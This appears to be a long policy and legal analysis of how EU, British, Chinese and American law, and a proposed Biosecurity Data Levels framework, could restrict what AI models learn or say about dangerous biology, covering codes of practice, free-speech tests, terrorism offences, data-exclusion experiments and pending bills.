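The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning their advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations, a threshold now under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times as high.

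Developers of these models must test them, "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55* reproduces these duties, which also cover models with open weights. The European Commission's *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the Act, names biological risks and mentions models that lower the barriers to developing weapons. The Act does not list information that a model must not reveal.

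Developers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. In *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories, and says xAI has signed only the part on safety. Meta and DeepSeek are not listed, so they have to satisfy the Commission another way.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires every developer that signs it to examine whether its model could enable a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident, for example by making a weapon significantly easier to design or acquire. The developer works out how such an attack might happen, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. It also defines measurable levels of ability, including at least one that the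 model has not reached, and uses them with a safety margin to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not go ahead. It must restrict or withhold the model as necessary, add safeguards and repeat the assessment. Before release, it must also send the Commission's AI Office a report that justifies the decision and lists the topics the model is meant to refuse.

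The weak point is that each developer sets its own standard of acceptable risk. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that developers keep considerable discretion, and that their biological tests are hard to compare because methods and baselines differ. It also finds that developers give less consistent attention to trusted-access programmes, which may give vetted users a less restricted model.

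### Does reducing risk mean withholding knowledge?

The code does not require a company to withhold knowledge if its model knows little biology. But suppose a company's tests show that its chatbot could significantly help a beginner produce a dangerous virus. The code's examples of safeguards include filtering the training data, filtering answers, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users, all of which keep some knowledge from someone. The company could rely on monitoring accounts instead, but an attacker might already have the answer by the time the company noticed.

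In practice, the duty to reduce risk becomes a duty to withhold once a model is capable enough. Unlike the withholding mandates that Congress might write, this duty lets the developer choose what to withhold and from whom. A company that publishes its weights has fewer options. Under Samwald and colleagues' text, safeguards must withstand retraining and suit the way the company releases the model. Trained refusals would rarely meet those requirements, so the company would usually have to remove the data or not publish the weights.

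The code does little to protect people who ask harmless questions. Signatories recognise the value of reducing biosecurity risks "without unduly reducing beneficial biomedical capabilities", but that wording appears in the introductory recitals and gives a blocked scientist no right to an answer. A filter as broad as the one Anthropic first put on Fable 5 would probably satisfy the code.

The EU's Court of Justice has decided that a law can require filtering without mentioning it. A 2019 copyright directive made large video platforms liable for users' uploads unless they made their best efforts to keep out works that copyright owners had identified. Poland challenged the directive, and in 2022 the court held that platforms handling so many uploads had no real alternative to automatic filters, so the directive itself limited users' freedom of expression. A biologist could make the same argument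 about Article 55. The argument would be weaker because AI developers have more options than the platforms did, but it would become much stronger if the Commission ordered a particular filter.

### What the Commission can order

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus became law in July 2026 and left the Commission's powers in place. The amendments also gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems that a company builds on its own model, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This is useful for restricting biological information because the filters that block it are usually part of such a system.

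The amended text, given in the European Commission's *Article 93*, lets the Commission "request" that a developer add safeguards, but only after evaluating the model and finding "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission may also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The text does not require such a finding for these harsher measures, only the general condition that a request be "necessary and appropriate". A court would probably expect comparable evidence anyway, because EU measures must be proportionate.

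A developer that ignores a request risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the limit would be €600 million. Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can also fine a developer directly for breaking the Act. The Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

Before making a request, the AI Office may open a formal dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers to add safeguards, the Commission can make that offer legally binding, which is the closest EU law comes to a mandate to withhold information. A company that offered to block questions about making viruses more contagious could then no longer remove the filter at will, though it could under SB 53.

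So far the Commission has mostly asked for information. It sent its first formal requests on August 24, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler). In September, after incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a spokesman said the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about safety incidents, and campaigners were urging it to move on to evaluations, fines and removals, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). None of this concerned biology. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), so it will depend heavily on what developers tell it.

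### A European test for a ban on answers

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom "to receive and impart information and ideas". The Convention binds 46 countries, including Britain. Article 11 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights gives at least the same protection against EU institutions, and against member states when they apply EU law. Neither the European Court of Human Rights nor the Court of Justice has settled whether these articles cover a chatbot's answers, but both texts explicitly include the reader's right to receive information, which American courts had to infer.

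A government may restrict this freedom if the restriction has a proper legal basis, pursues a legitimate aim and is "necessary in a democratic society". Suppose the EU forbade public chatbots to answer hazardous questions about biology.

The legal basis has to be public and precise enough for people to foresee what it forbids. A ban on "hazardous biological information" would probably be too vague, and putting the details in a secret list would not solve the problem. In 2009 the Court of Justice ruled on the case of Gottfried Heinrich, whom officials in Vienna had removed from an aircraft for carrying tennis rackets. The list of forbidden items was in an unpublished annex to an EU regulation, and the court held that the annex could not bind passengers. Developers could receive confidential test questions under a biological ban, but its published text would have to describe the forbidden subjects.

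The aim would cause no difficulty, since Article 10 expressly allows restrictions for national security, public safety, health and the prevention of crime.

Most of the argument would be about necessity, which requires a "pressing social need" and a proportionate response. The Spycatcher case of 1991 would help a challenger. British courts had stopped two newspapers from reporting the memoirs of Peter Wright, a former intelligence officer. The European Court of Human Rights found the injunctions justified until the book came out in the United States, but not afterwards, because the information was no longer secret. A ban on repeating published virology would therefore be harder to defend than a ban on helping users combine papers and correct failed experiments, since that help is not already public.

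Blocking too much lawful material can also violate Article 10. In 2012 the court ruled against Turkey for blocking all of Google Sites because of one website. The block had cut off access to a doctoral student's academic pages.

The main difference from American law is that legislators have more freedom to choose a general rule. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld Britain's ban on political advertising on television by nine votes to eight. It said the central question was whether Parliament had struck a reasonable balance, rather than whether it could have chosen a less restrictive rule, as it would be under strict scrutiny. The court also allows prior restraints, although it examines them with particular care, so a licensing rule like the one Dutch officials applied to the bird flu paper is not presumed invalid.

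The European Court of Human Rights would therefore probably uphold a narrow ban that gave verified researchers access, though US courts might strike it down. The EU's Court of Justice could be more demanding than the Human Rights Court. It generally expects EU legislators to choose the least burdensome of several suitable measures, and it upheld the copyright directive only because the directive protected lawful uploads and gave users a way to complain. It added that a filter unable to distinguish properly between lawful and unlawful material would violate Article 11. No European law yet defines which answers about biology are unlawful, so a filter would have no legal standard to apply.

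### Britain punishes the person who collects the information

American criminal law on weapons instructions is aimed at the person who shares them, but section 58 of Britain's Terrorism Act 2000 also covers the person who receives them. It is an offence to collect, record or possess information likely to be useful to someone preparing an act of terrorism and, since 2019, to view it online. Prosecutors do not have to prove that the defendant had a terrorist purpose, and the maximum sentence is 15 years.

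Judges have limited the offence to information that by its nature gives practical help to terrorists. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, said the offence does not cover everyday material such as maps and timetables, even if a bomber would find them useful. A virology textbook should fall outside the offence for the same reason, but a manual for spreading a disease would not.

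A defendant with a "reasonable excuse" is not guilty. Once the defendant produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it. Since 2019 the Act has stated that academic research and journalism are reasonable excuses. A defendant also has a reasonable excuse if they did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained such information. In 2017, before that change, a jury acquitted Josh Walker, a student who had printed parts of *The Anarchist Cookbook* for a university role-playing game. Terence Brown, who ran a business selling discs of instructions for making bombs and poisons, received a three-year sentence in 2011. Under the American law, section 842(p), prosecutors would have had to prove intent or knowledge.

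The European Court of Human Rights rejected a challenge to section 58 in 2011, finding the offence clear enough and proportionate, partly because the law allows a defence of reasonable excuse. This suggests that Article 10 leaves room for laws on dangerous biological instructions. But unlike a criminal trial, a filter blocks everyone, whatever their reasons.

If a chatbot gave a user a usable plan for a biological attack, the user could commit the offence by saving it. It is less clear whether the developer could commit it by possessing the model's weights. A company can possess a record, but it commits the offence only if it knows what kind of information the record contains, and nobody can find a weapon plan by reading a model's weights.

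The Online Safety Act 2023 comes closer to a duty to withhold. It requires certain online services to take proportionate steps to keep users from encountering illegal content, including content that amounts to a terrorism offence. Ofcom, the regulator, said in 2024 that this duty covers some chatbots, such as those that search several websites for an answer. Yet most biology answers are not illegal content, because whether there is an offence depends on someone's state of mind or lack of an excuse.

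### Nuclear sites, pathogens and the 2001 Act

Britain protects some nuclear information separately. Under section 79 of the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, anyone who discloses information that might endanger the security of a nuclear site or nuclear material can go to prison for up to seven years. The prosecution must show that the person intended the danger or was reckless about it. Section 80 lets ministers prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment, and they did so in 2004. Both sections apply to people who have never worked for the government.

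A different part of the same Act regulates laboratories that hold listed pathogens. The laboratories must tell the government about the pathogens, give the police details of their security and staff, and exclude people whom ministers bar. This part does not forbid scientists to disclose what they learn about the pathogens, so Britain has no biological version of sections 79 and 80.

The nearest rule is section 54 of the Terrorism Act, which makes it an offence to give instruction in making or using biological weapons. The offence includes making instruction available to the public, so it covers websites as well as private lessons. A person who acted wholly for a purpose other than terrorism has a defence. A developer selling a general chatbot would ordinarily have that defence, and a scientist publishing a paper certainly would.

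### China's rules for generative AI

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect in August 2023 and apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Article 4 forbids content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, along with much political content. Article 14 requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model by further training or other means, and report to the authorities. The Measures therefore require providers to withhold some information, but they do not mention pathogens. To apply them to a dangerous biology answer, officials would have to treat the answer as a threat to national security or as illegal under another law.

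The technical standards are more specific about testing. A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260-003, lists 31 kinds of risk, mostly political content, discrimination and violations of commercial or personal rights. A model should refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of acceptable ones. The second limit discourages overblocking, for which the European code sets no numerical limit. TC260-003 also tells providers to pay attention to the use of AI for making biological weapons, but sets no test for it. A national standard based on the document took effect in November 2025. The standard is formally only recommended, but companies have good reason to follow it when they register a service with the regulator.

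The same committee's 2024 AI Safety Governance Framework advises developers not to train models on sensitive data about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. A second version in 2025 warned that models could spread knowledge of these weapons to extremists. Both versions are guidance and carry no penalties.

China's Biosecurity Law, in force since April 2021, forbids anyone to develop biological weapons or help others to do so. It also requires approval or registration for riskier biotechnology research, and controls equipment and technology that could be used in an attack. These rules bind laboratories and traders, but the law does not restrict what AI developers may let a model explain. Organisations must also notify the government before giving foreigners information about the country's human genetic resources, a rule meant to keep Chinese data in the country.

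China's amended Cybersecurity Law added an article on AI in January 2026, but the article mainly commits the state to supporting the technology and strengthening supervision. In November, China's economic planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life of an AI system, according to the news site ifeng. The promise itself imposes no duty, and a statute was unlikely to follow within weeks because Chinese statutes normally go through three readings.

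If Chinese legislators wrote a biological rule, the courts could not strike it down for violating the freedom of speech mentioned in China's constitution. The larger gap is that the 2023 Measures exempt developers that do not offer a service to the mainland public, so a company that only publishes a model's weights for download may have no duties under them.

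## Proposals for a legal category of restricted biological data

In *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (2026), the law professor Bloomfield, with Berke and other colleagues, proposed a legal category of restricted biological data. American, European, British and Chinese law have no general category of this kind. The proposal would restrict certain new data about viruses before AI developers can get them, but would leave existing data alone. It does not include rules about what a chatbot may say. A four-page article in the journal *Science* presented the idea to a wider audience in February 2026.

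The proposal grew out of a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference, as Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield discussed on the podcast *Scaling Laws* (2026). Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reported that more than 100 researchers had endorsed the framework. Bloomfield and colleagues write only that the researchers at the meeting endorsed data controls in general.

### Five levels of data

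The framework sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI model could learn from it. The name imitates laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

| Level | What a model could learn | Access |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Anything not covered by the other levels | Open to everyone |
| 1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Open to users whose activity the data provider logs and limits |
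| 2 | How viruses that could cause animal pandemics behave, such as how they cross between species | Open to users with a verified identity |
| 3 | What makes viruses that infect people dangerous, such as how easily they spread | Requires approval for the intended use |
| 4 | What could make a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than known natural strains | Requires screening beforehand |

Bloomfield and colleagues expect the vast majority of biological data to stay at level 0. They call the other levels preliminary and want researchers to test whether each kind of data gives a model the abilities they fear.

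Scientists would use data at the two highest levels inside a "trusted research environment", a secure computer system. Researchers send their programs to the system instead of downloading the data, and it releases only results that someone has checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way through OpenSAFELY. Such systems have not yet had to support large AI training runs, which need far more computing power.

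Data providers could hide a watermark in a dataset to trace a leak, but the mark may not survive editing. Bloomfield and colleagues also concede that it may be impossible to keep sensitive data hidden throughout a research project. The controls they list for the upper levels include facial recognition and software that identifies users by how they type, which many scientists would probably find intrusive.

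These environments could impose duties on AI developers. A developer that trained a model on the most hazardous data would have to keep the model's weights inside the environment. For less hazardous data, the operator could release the model only if the developer agreed to specified safeguards, which might include filtering the model's answers. The developer would then have a contractual duty to withhold knowledge, even though no statute specified what to withhold. It could avoid that duty by not using the data, but if the law barred access to every other source, a court might doubt that the developer had much choice.

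### The Pathogen Data Board

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board of experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would write rules assigning new data to levels. A rule might specify a family of viruses, the characteristics an experiment measures and the quantity of data it produces.

Suppose a vaccine company plans a large study of how changes in a human virus affect immunity. Its lead scientist would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool supplied by the Board. A local or regional committee would review the classification by a fixed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment. The company could appeal the result to an independent body.

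The deadlines and appeals respond to complaints about the National Institutes of Health, which controls access to some human genetic data to protect privacy. Its committees can take months to answer a request, and scientists have found some refusals arbitrary and hard to challenge. The agency is the world's largest funder of basic research, and Bloomfield and colleagues think a funder is too close to scientists to judge the risks of their work objectively. They would make a separate board responsible for judging those risks.

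The rules would bind all scientists, including those who take no federal money. This would fill the largest gap in current policy on dual-use research, which mostly works through grant conditions. But the proposal includes no penalties, and a privately funded laboratory that ignored the Board would have no federal grant to lose, so Congress would have to add fines or some other sanction.

Under a born-secret rule, scientists could produce restricted data unexpectedly, as the Australian mousepox researchers would have. The Board's rules would let a scientist tell from a study's design whether the data needed protection, but only for planned measurements. The Australians were studying fertility, so they might well have put their data at level 0 and discovered the mistake afterwards. A rule based partly on the quantity of data could also miss a short paper that reports one alarming finding.

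### How the proposal differs from Restricted Data

Both systems cover private researchers and can apply before any official has seen the information. They differ in most other ways.

| Feature | Restricted Data | Biosecurity Data Levels |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers control | The subject, such as weapon design | What an AI model could learn from the data |
| Who decides | Congress, through the statutory definition; officials decide what to release | The Board writes the rules; scientists apply them and committees check |
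| Existing knowledge | Covered unless officials have declassified it | Not covered |
| Private researchers | Covered | Covered |
| Who may use the information | People with clearance or a permit | Any qualified researcher who meets the conditions for that level |
| Penalties | Up to life in prison for the worst offences | None specified |
| Appeal | Anyone may propose declassification | Appeal to an independent body |
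| Release | When publication would not create undue risk, with no automatic date | When the Board revises its rules, or during a serious outbreak |

The most important difference between the two systems is how they treat existing knowledge. The government already held most nuclear weapons secrets in 1946, whereas decades of virus data are public. Bloomfield and colleagues would restrict only new data, which avoids the impossible task of recalling what is already public. However, everything published before the law took effect would remain available to anyone training a model.

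Restricted Data also covers ideas, however they are expressed. A physicist who explains a secret weapon design in conversation has communicated Restricted Data. The Biosecurity Data Levels, by contrast, are meant for datasets that could train a model. Scientists could presumably still explain in general terms what they had learned from restricted datasets, although the Board would have to decide how much detail an article could include before it counted as a dataset itself.

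The proposal resembles nuclear secrecy in relying on a bottleneck. Biology has no scarce material like plutonium, but Bloomfield and colleagues argue that good experimental data are hard to get. Computing power and AI software are becoming easier to obtain, while producing biological data still takes money and expertise. The comparison is limited, because someone who steals a dataset can easily copy it for many other people.

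### What happens when developers leave data out

The case for controlling biological data depends on evidence that AI models are less capable without it. Two developers of biological AI models have tested this by excluding viruses from their training data.

ESM3 is a model that designs proteins. Leaving viral proteins out of its training data noticeably reduced its scores on tests involving viruses, according to Bloomfield and colleagues.

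Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion base pairs, the chemical units of DNA, according to *The time window before biological AI spreads*. Its developers deliberately left out viruses that infect humans and other complex organisms. The finished model was worse at modelling the sequences of human viruses and at predicting how changes would affect them. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors tested Evo 2 and found that further training on the missing kind of data can restore some of the lost ability.

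These results support the idea that data shape what a specialised model can do, but they are weaker evidence that the proposed law would work. The developers removed data on whole groups of existing viruses, whereas the law would withhold only data that scientists have not yet produced. Its effect would depend on how much those future data add to what is already public.

A virus's genetic sequence does not directly show how well the virus spreads or how ill it makes people, because cells and bodies are complicated. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore expect that a model needs experimental measurements linking sequences to these effects, and they reserve most of the higher levels of their framework for such data. They acknowledge that several existing models use sequences alone to predict how well a virus will grow and survive. If training on enough ordinary sequences can give models the same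 abilities as training on the measurements, restricting the measurements will achieve much less, and the framework will need revision.

The evidence also shows that a rule for developers alone would be inadequate. Evo 2's developers chose to exclude viruses from its training data, but anyone can download the model and train it further. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the framework, told Axios that researchers with a legitimate purpose should have access to sensitive data, but that nobody should post them "anonymously on the internet where no one can track who downloads" them. A control on the data would apply to anyone retraining the model as well as to its original developer. Bloomfield and colleagues think it could make open models safer to release, because people who downloaded them would lack the data needed to add dangerous abilities.

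A data law would have less effect on chatbots. Pannu said the concern was not ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude, which learn much of their biology from papers and textbooks. Those sources would remain open, so a chatbot could lawfully explain everything in the published literature, including how to interpret a finding or fix a failed experiment. If Congress wanted to stop such help, it would still need a rule about what chatbots may answer.

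A data law would not necessarily be easier to defend in court than a ban on training. The Board's rules would stop some scientists from posting their own results, which a training ban would not do, so the rules would face a stronger free-speech objection.

### Reviewing papers instead of data

In 2010, before AI training data were a concern, Vanzant considered two ways to restrict biological papers. One was the voluntary review that the National Academies recommended in 2004, in which scientists and journals would check papers for security risks themselves.

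Vanzant thought this plan would clearly be constitutional because the government would not stop anyone from publishing. A professional society that punished a member for ignoring its review would not violate the First Amendment, because the society is private. Scientists might also comply more willingly with rules they had helped to write. But journals lack the government's intelligence about which groups want biological weapons.

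The second was compulsory review modelled on the Invention Secrecy Act, with criminal penalties for researchers who disobeyed a secrecy order. Vanzant suggested limiting each order to a year or less, during which officials could prepare for the danger. Patent secrecy orders can be renewed indefinitely, but Vanzant expected courts to treat indefinite renewal of these orders as an unconstitutional prior restraint. A year might be enough to warn hospitals or change a diagnostic test, but it would often be too short to develop a vaccine.

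Vanzant ended by rejecting compulsory review, arguing that an agency could not read so many papers carefully without long delays. Depending on how broadly it was written, a law would either miss unforeseen dangers or restrict harmless work. The threat of prosecution might also drive talented people out of the field. Vanzant preferred voluntary review combined with police and intelligence work against people who were planning attacks.

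Part of this argument rests on weak evidence. Researchers published the genetic sequence of the 1918 influenza virus in 2005, and Vanzant took the lack of harm since then as a sign that fears about publication might be misplaced. But five years without an attack is too short a period to judge the risk of a rare event. Vanzant also noted that common flu treatments work against that virus, so it is a poor guide to the risk of publishing findings about diseases that have no treatment.

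The objection about the number of papers is stronger, but the Pathogen Data Board would partly avoid it because researchers would sort their own data under published rules, and most would need no further review. Vanzant's objection that an author can defeat any restriction by publishing first would still apply. The scientist who runs an experiment has the data before it enters any secure system, so compliance would depend on that scientist's honesty and fear of punishment.

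Neither Vanzant nor Bloomfield and colleagues would make a whole field of biology secret. Volokh's tentative exception for speech that could cause extraordinary harm comes closer to a born-secret rule. Volokh did not work out who would administer the exception, but the Board's system of levels and appeals would be one way to administer it.

### Outbreaks

Scientists need to share data fastest when a new disease appears. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post from the University of Virginia, applies the framework to the start of that pandemic. Researchers shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus entered human cells, and vaccine makers chose their designs before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. The blog post suggests that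 much of the early laboratory data would have been at level 3 or 4. The genome would probably have been at level 1, so scientists could have obtained it but not posted it for anonymous download.

Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated this problem and proposed lifting the restrictions for any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. But it is difficult to decide when an outbreak is significant. In January 2020 nobody knew how far SARS-CoV-2 would spread, and an expert panel might have spent the most valuable weeks debating whether the outbreak qualified.

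Congress could instead suspend the restrictions automatically once health officials confirmed that a new virus was spreading among people. The Board could restore them if the outbreak died out. This would be much faster, but restoring the restrictions would protect only later data, because scientists could not take back what they had already posted. Congress would have to accept that some dangerous data would become public during false alarms. That seems reasonable, since a delay in a real pandemic could lead to many deaths.

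### Unclear boundaries

Biology has few clear lines between dangerous and harmless information, and the framework does not remove this problem. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise existing research policies for asking scientists whether a dangerous result is "reasonably anticipated", which they consider too vague. Yet their own definitions of levels 1 to 4 all cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model certain things. They would leave the Board to turn these definitions into precise technical rules, which would be the hardest part of the work.

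The levels may also cover more than intended. Level 1 could include the genetic sequence of almost any virus that infects a plant or animal, so a scientist studying a tomato virus might need to manage access to the data. The controls at that level are light, but they would still stop scientists from posting these sequences for anyone to download.

Broad restrictions also hinder AI development. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that developers keep a model from learning something dangerous mainly by excluding large swaths of data, while the most competitive models train on as much as they can get. Virus data that could teach a model something dangerous can also help it design a safer vaccine. Bloomfield and colleagues reply that approved researchers could still train on restricted data in a secure environment. That would work for a large university,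 but a small laboratory would need the subsidised system that Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund.

*Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* proposes a more selective approach. Developers would weigh the risks and benefits before training a biological model that was likely to gain a dangerous ability or would use sensitive biological data. Most biological models would need no review. The review could cover training on old, public data, which the Pathogen Data Board could not restrict. But it would depend on developers reporting their plans, and it would not stop someone from secretly retraining a published model.

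### Research abroad

A scientist who finds the American rules too strict could do the same experiment in another country and post the data there. Some researchers have already reacted this way to the 2025 presidential order on gain-of-function research, according to Gillum. American developers could then download the data, unless Congress also restricted its use.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They think this is possible because no country benefits from the spread of dangerous AI abilities, and they cite the Human Genome Project as an example of international cooperation on data. The example is weak support for their view because countries joined that project to share data, and each gained from what the others released. An agreement to withhold data would give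 each country a reason to cheat, because its scientists could work faster without the restrictions.

China's voluntary AI Safety Governance Framework already advises developers against training on sensitive data of this kind, so there is some common ground. But two governments could easily disagree about which data are sensitive.

Even partial agreement might be useful, because if the countries that produce most of the relevant data restricted it, people elsewhere would have to repeat expensive experiments to get it. As with nuclear secrecy after 1949, the law might delay the spread of an ability without preventing it.

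### What Congress is considering

The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) still described the Biosecurity Data Levels as a proposal. Three biological data bills before Congress are mainly about producing better data for research and AI, and would not enact the levels. OpenAI endorsed all three bills on September 15, saying they would help keep AI models from worsening the threat of biological weapons, Reuters reported in *OpenAI soutient les projets de loi présentés au Congrès américain concernant l'IA* (2026).

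The U.S. Senate's *Web of Biological Data Act of 2026* comes closest to a system of levels. It would pay a national laboratory to build a single portal where researchers could find biological data, especially data from federally funded work. The bill would require "tiered" access controls based on how sensitive the data are, and would limit access for hostile countries and for countries that do not share their own data. It would authorise $310 million for the first phase, and the portal would open to American researchers in general within five years.

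Senator Todd Young introduced the bill on June 11, and the Senate referred it to its energy committee. Young chairs the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology. In *Congress Takes Steps to Make Biological Data a Strategic National Resource* (2026), the commission presented the bill as a way to make American biology more competitive.

The bill does not define the tiers or say which pathogen data belong in them. A 12-member advisory board would oversee the portal, but the bill requires only one member to be an expert on biosecurity research. A company that kept its virus data on its own computers could still publish them, and an AI developer could train on anything it obtained elsewhere. But officials could use the portal to try out the Biosecurity Data Levels on the government's own collections first, without restricting private scientists.

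The second bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI-Ready Bio-Data Standards Act* (2026), would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology to set standards that make data from certain federally funded research suitable for training AI. The institute's director could decide that a dataset should not count as ready for AI, even if it met the definition. The director might do this for a dangerous dataset, but doing so would not make the data secret. Without levels like those Bloomfield and colleagues propose, the bill could make some risky data easier to use.

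The third, the SCALE Biology Act, would set up a programme at the same institute to improve measurement and technical standards in biology. The House Science Committee approved it by voice vote in July. Its main purpose is to make biological data more reliable, though its other goals include promoting safe and secure biotechnology.

Federal agencies could act on their own data without waiting for Congress. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, proposes one tiered framework to replace agencies' separate data-sharing agreements. Bloomfield and colleagues would also accept rules from the National Institutes of Health as a temporary measure. Such rules could take effect sooner, but they would mostly bind scientists the agency funds, leaving out the private laboratories that the Board was meant to cover.

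Another Senate bill, Senator Tom Cotton's Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, would apply the restriction later, when someone orders synthetic DNA. It would make companies that sell the DNA screen their customers and check orders for dangerous sequences, according to the National Law Review's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* (2026). Scientists could still publish a sequence, and people could still use an AI model to explain it, but they would have to pass the screening to have a supplier make the DNA.
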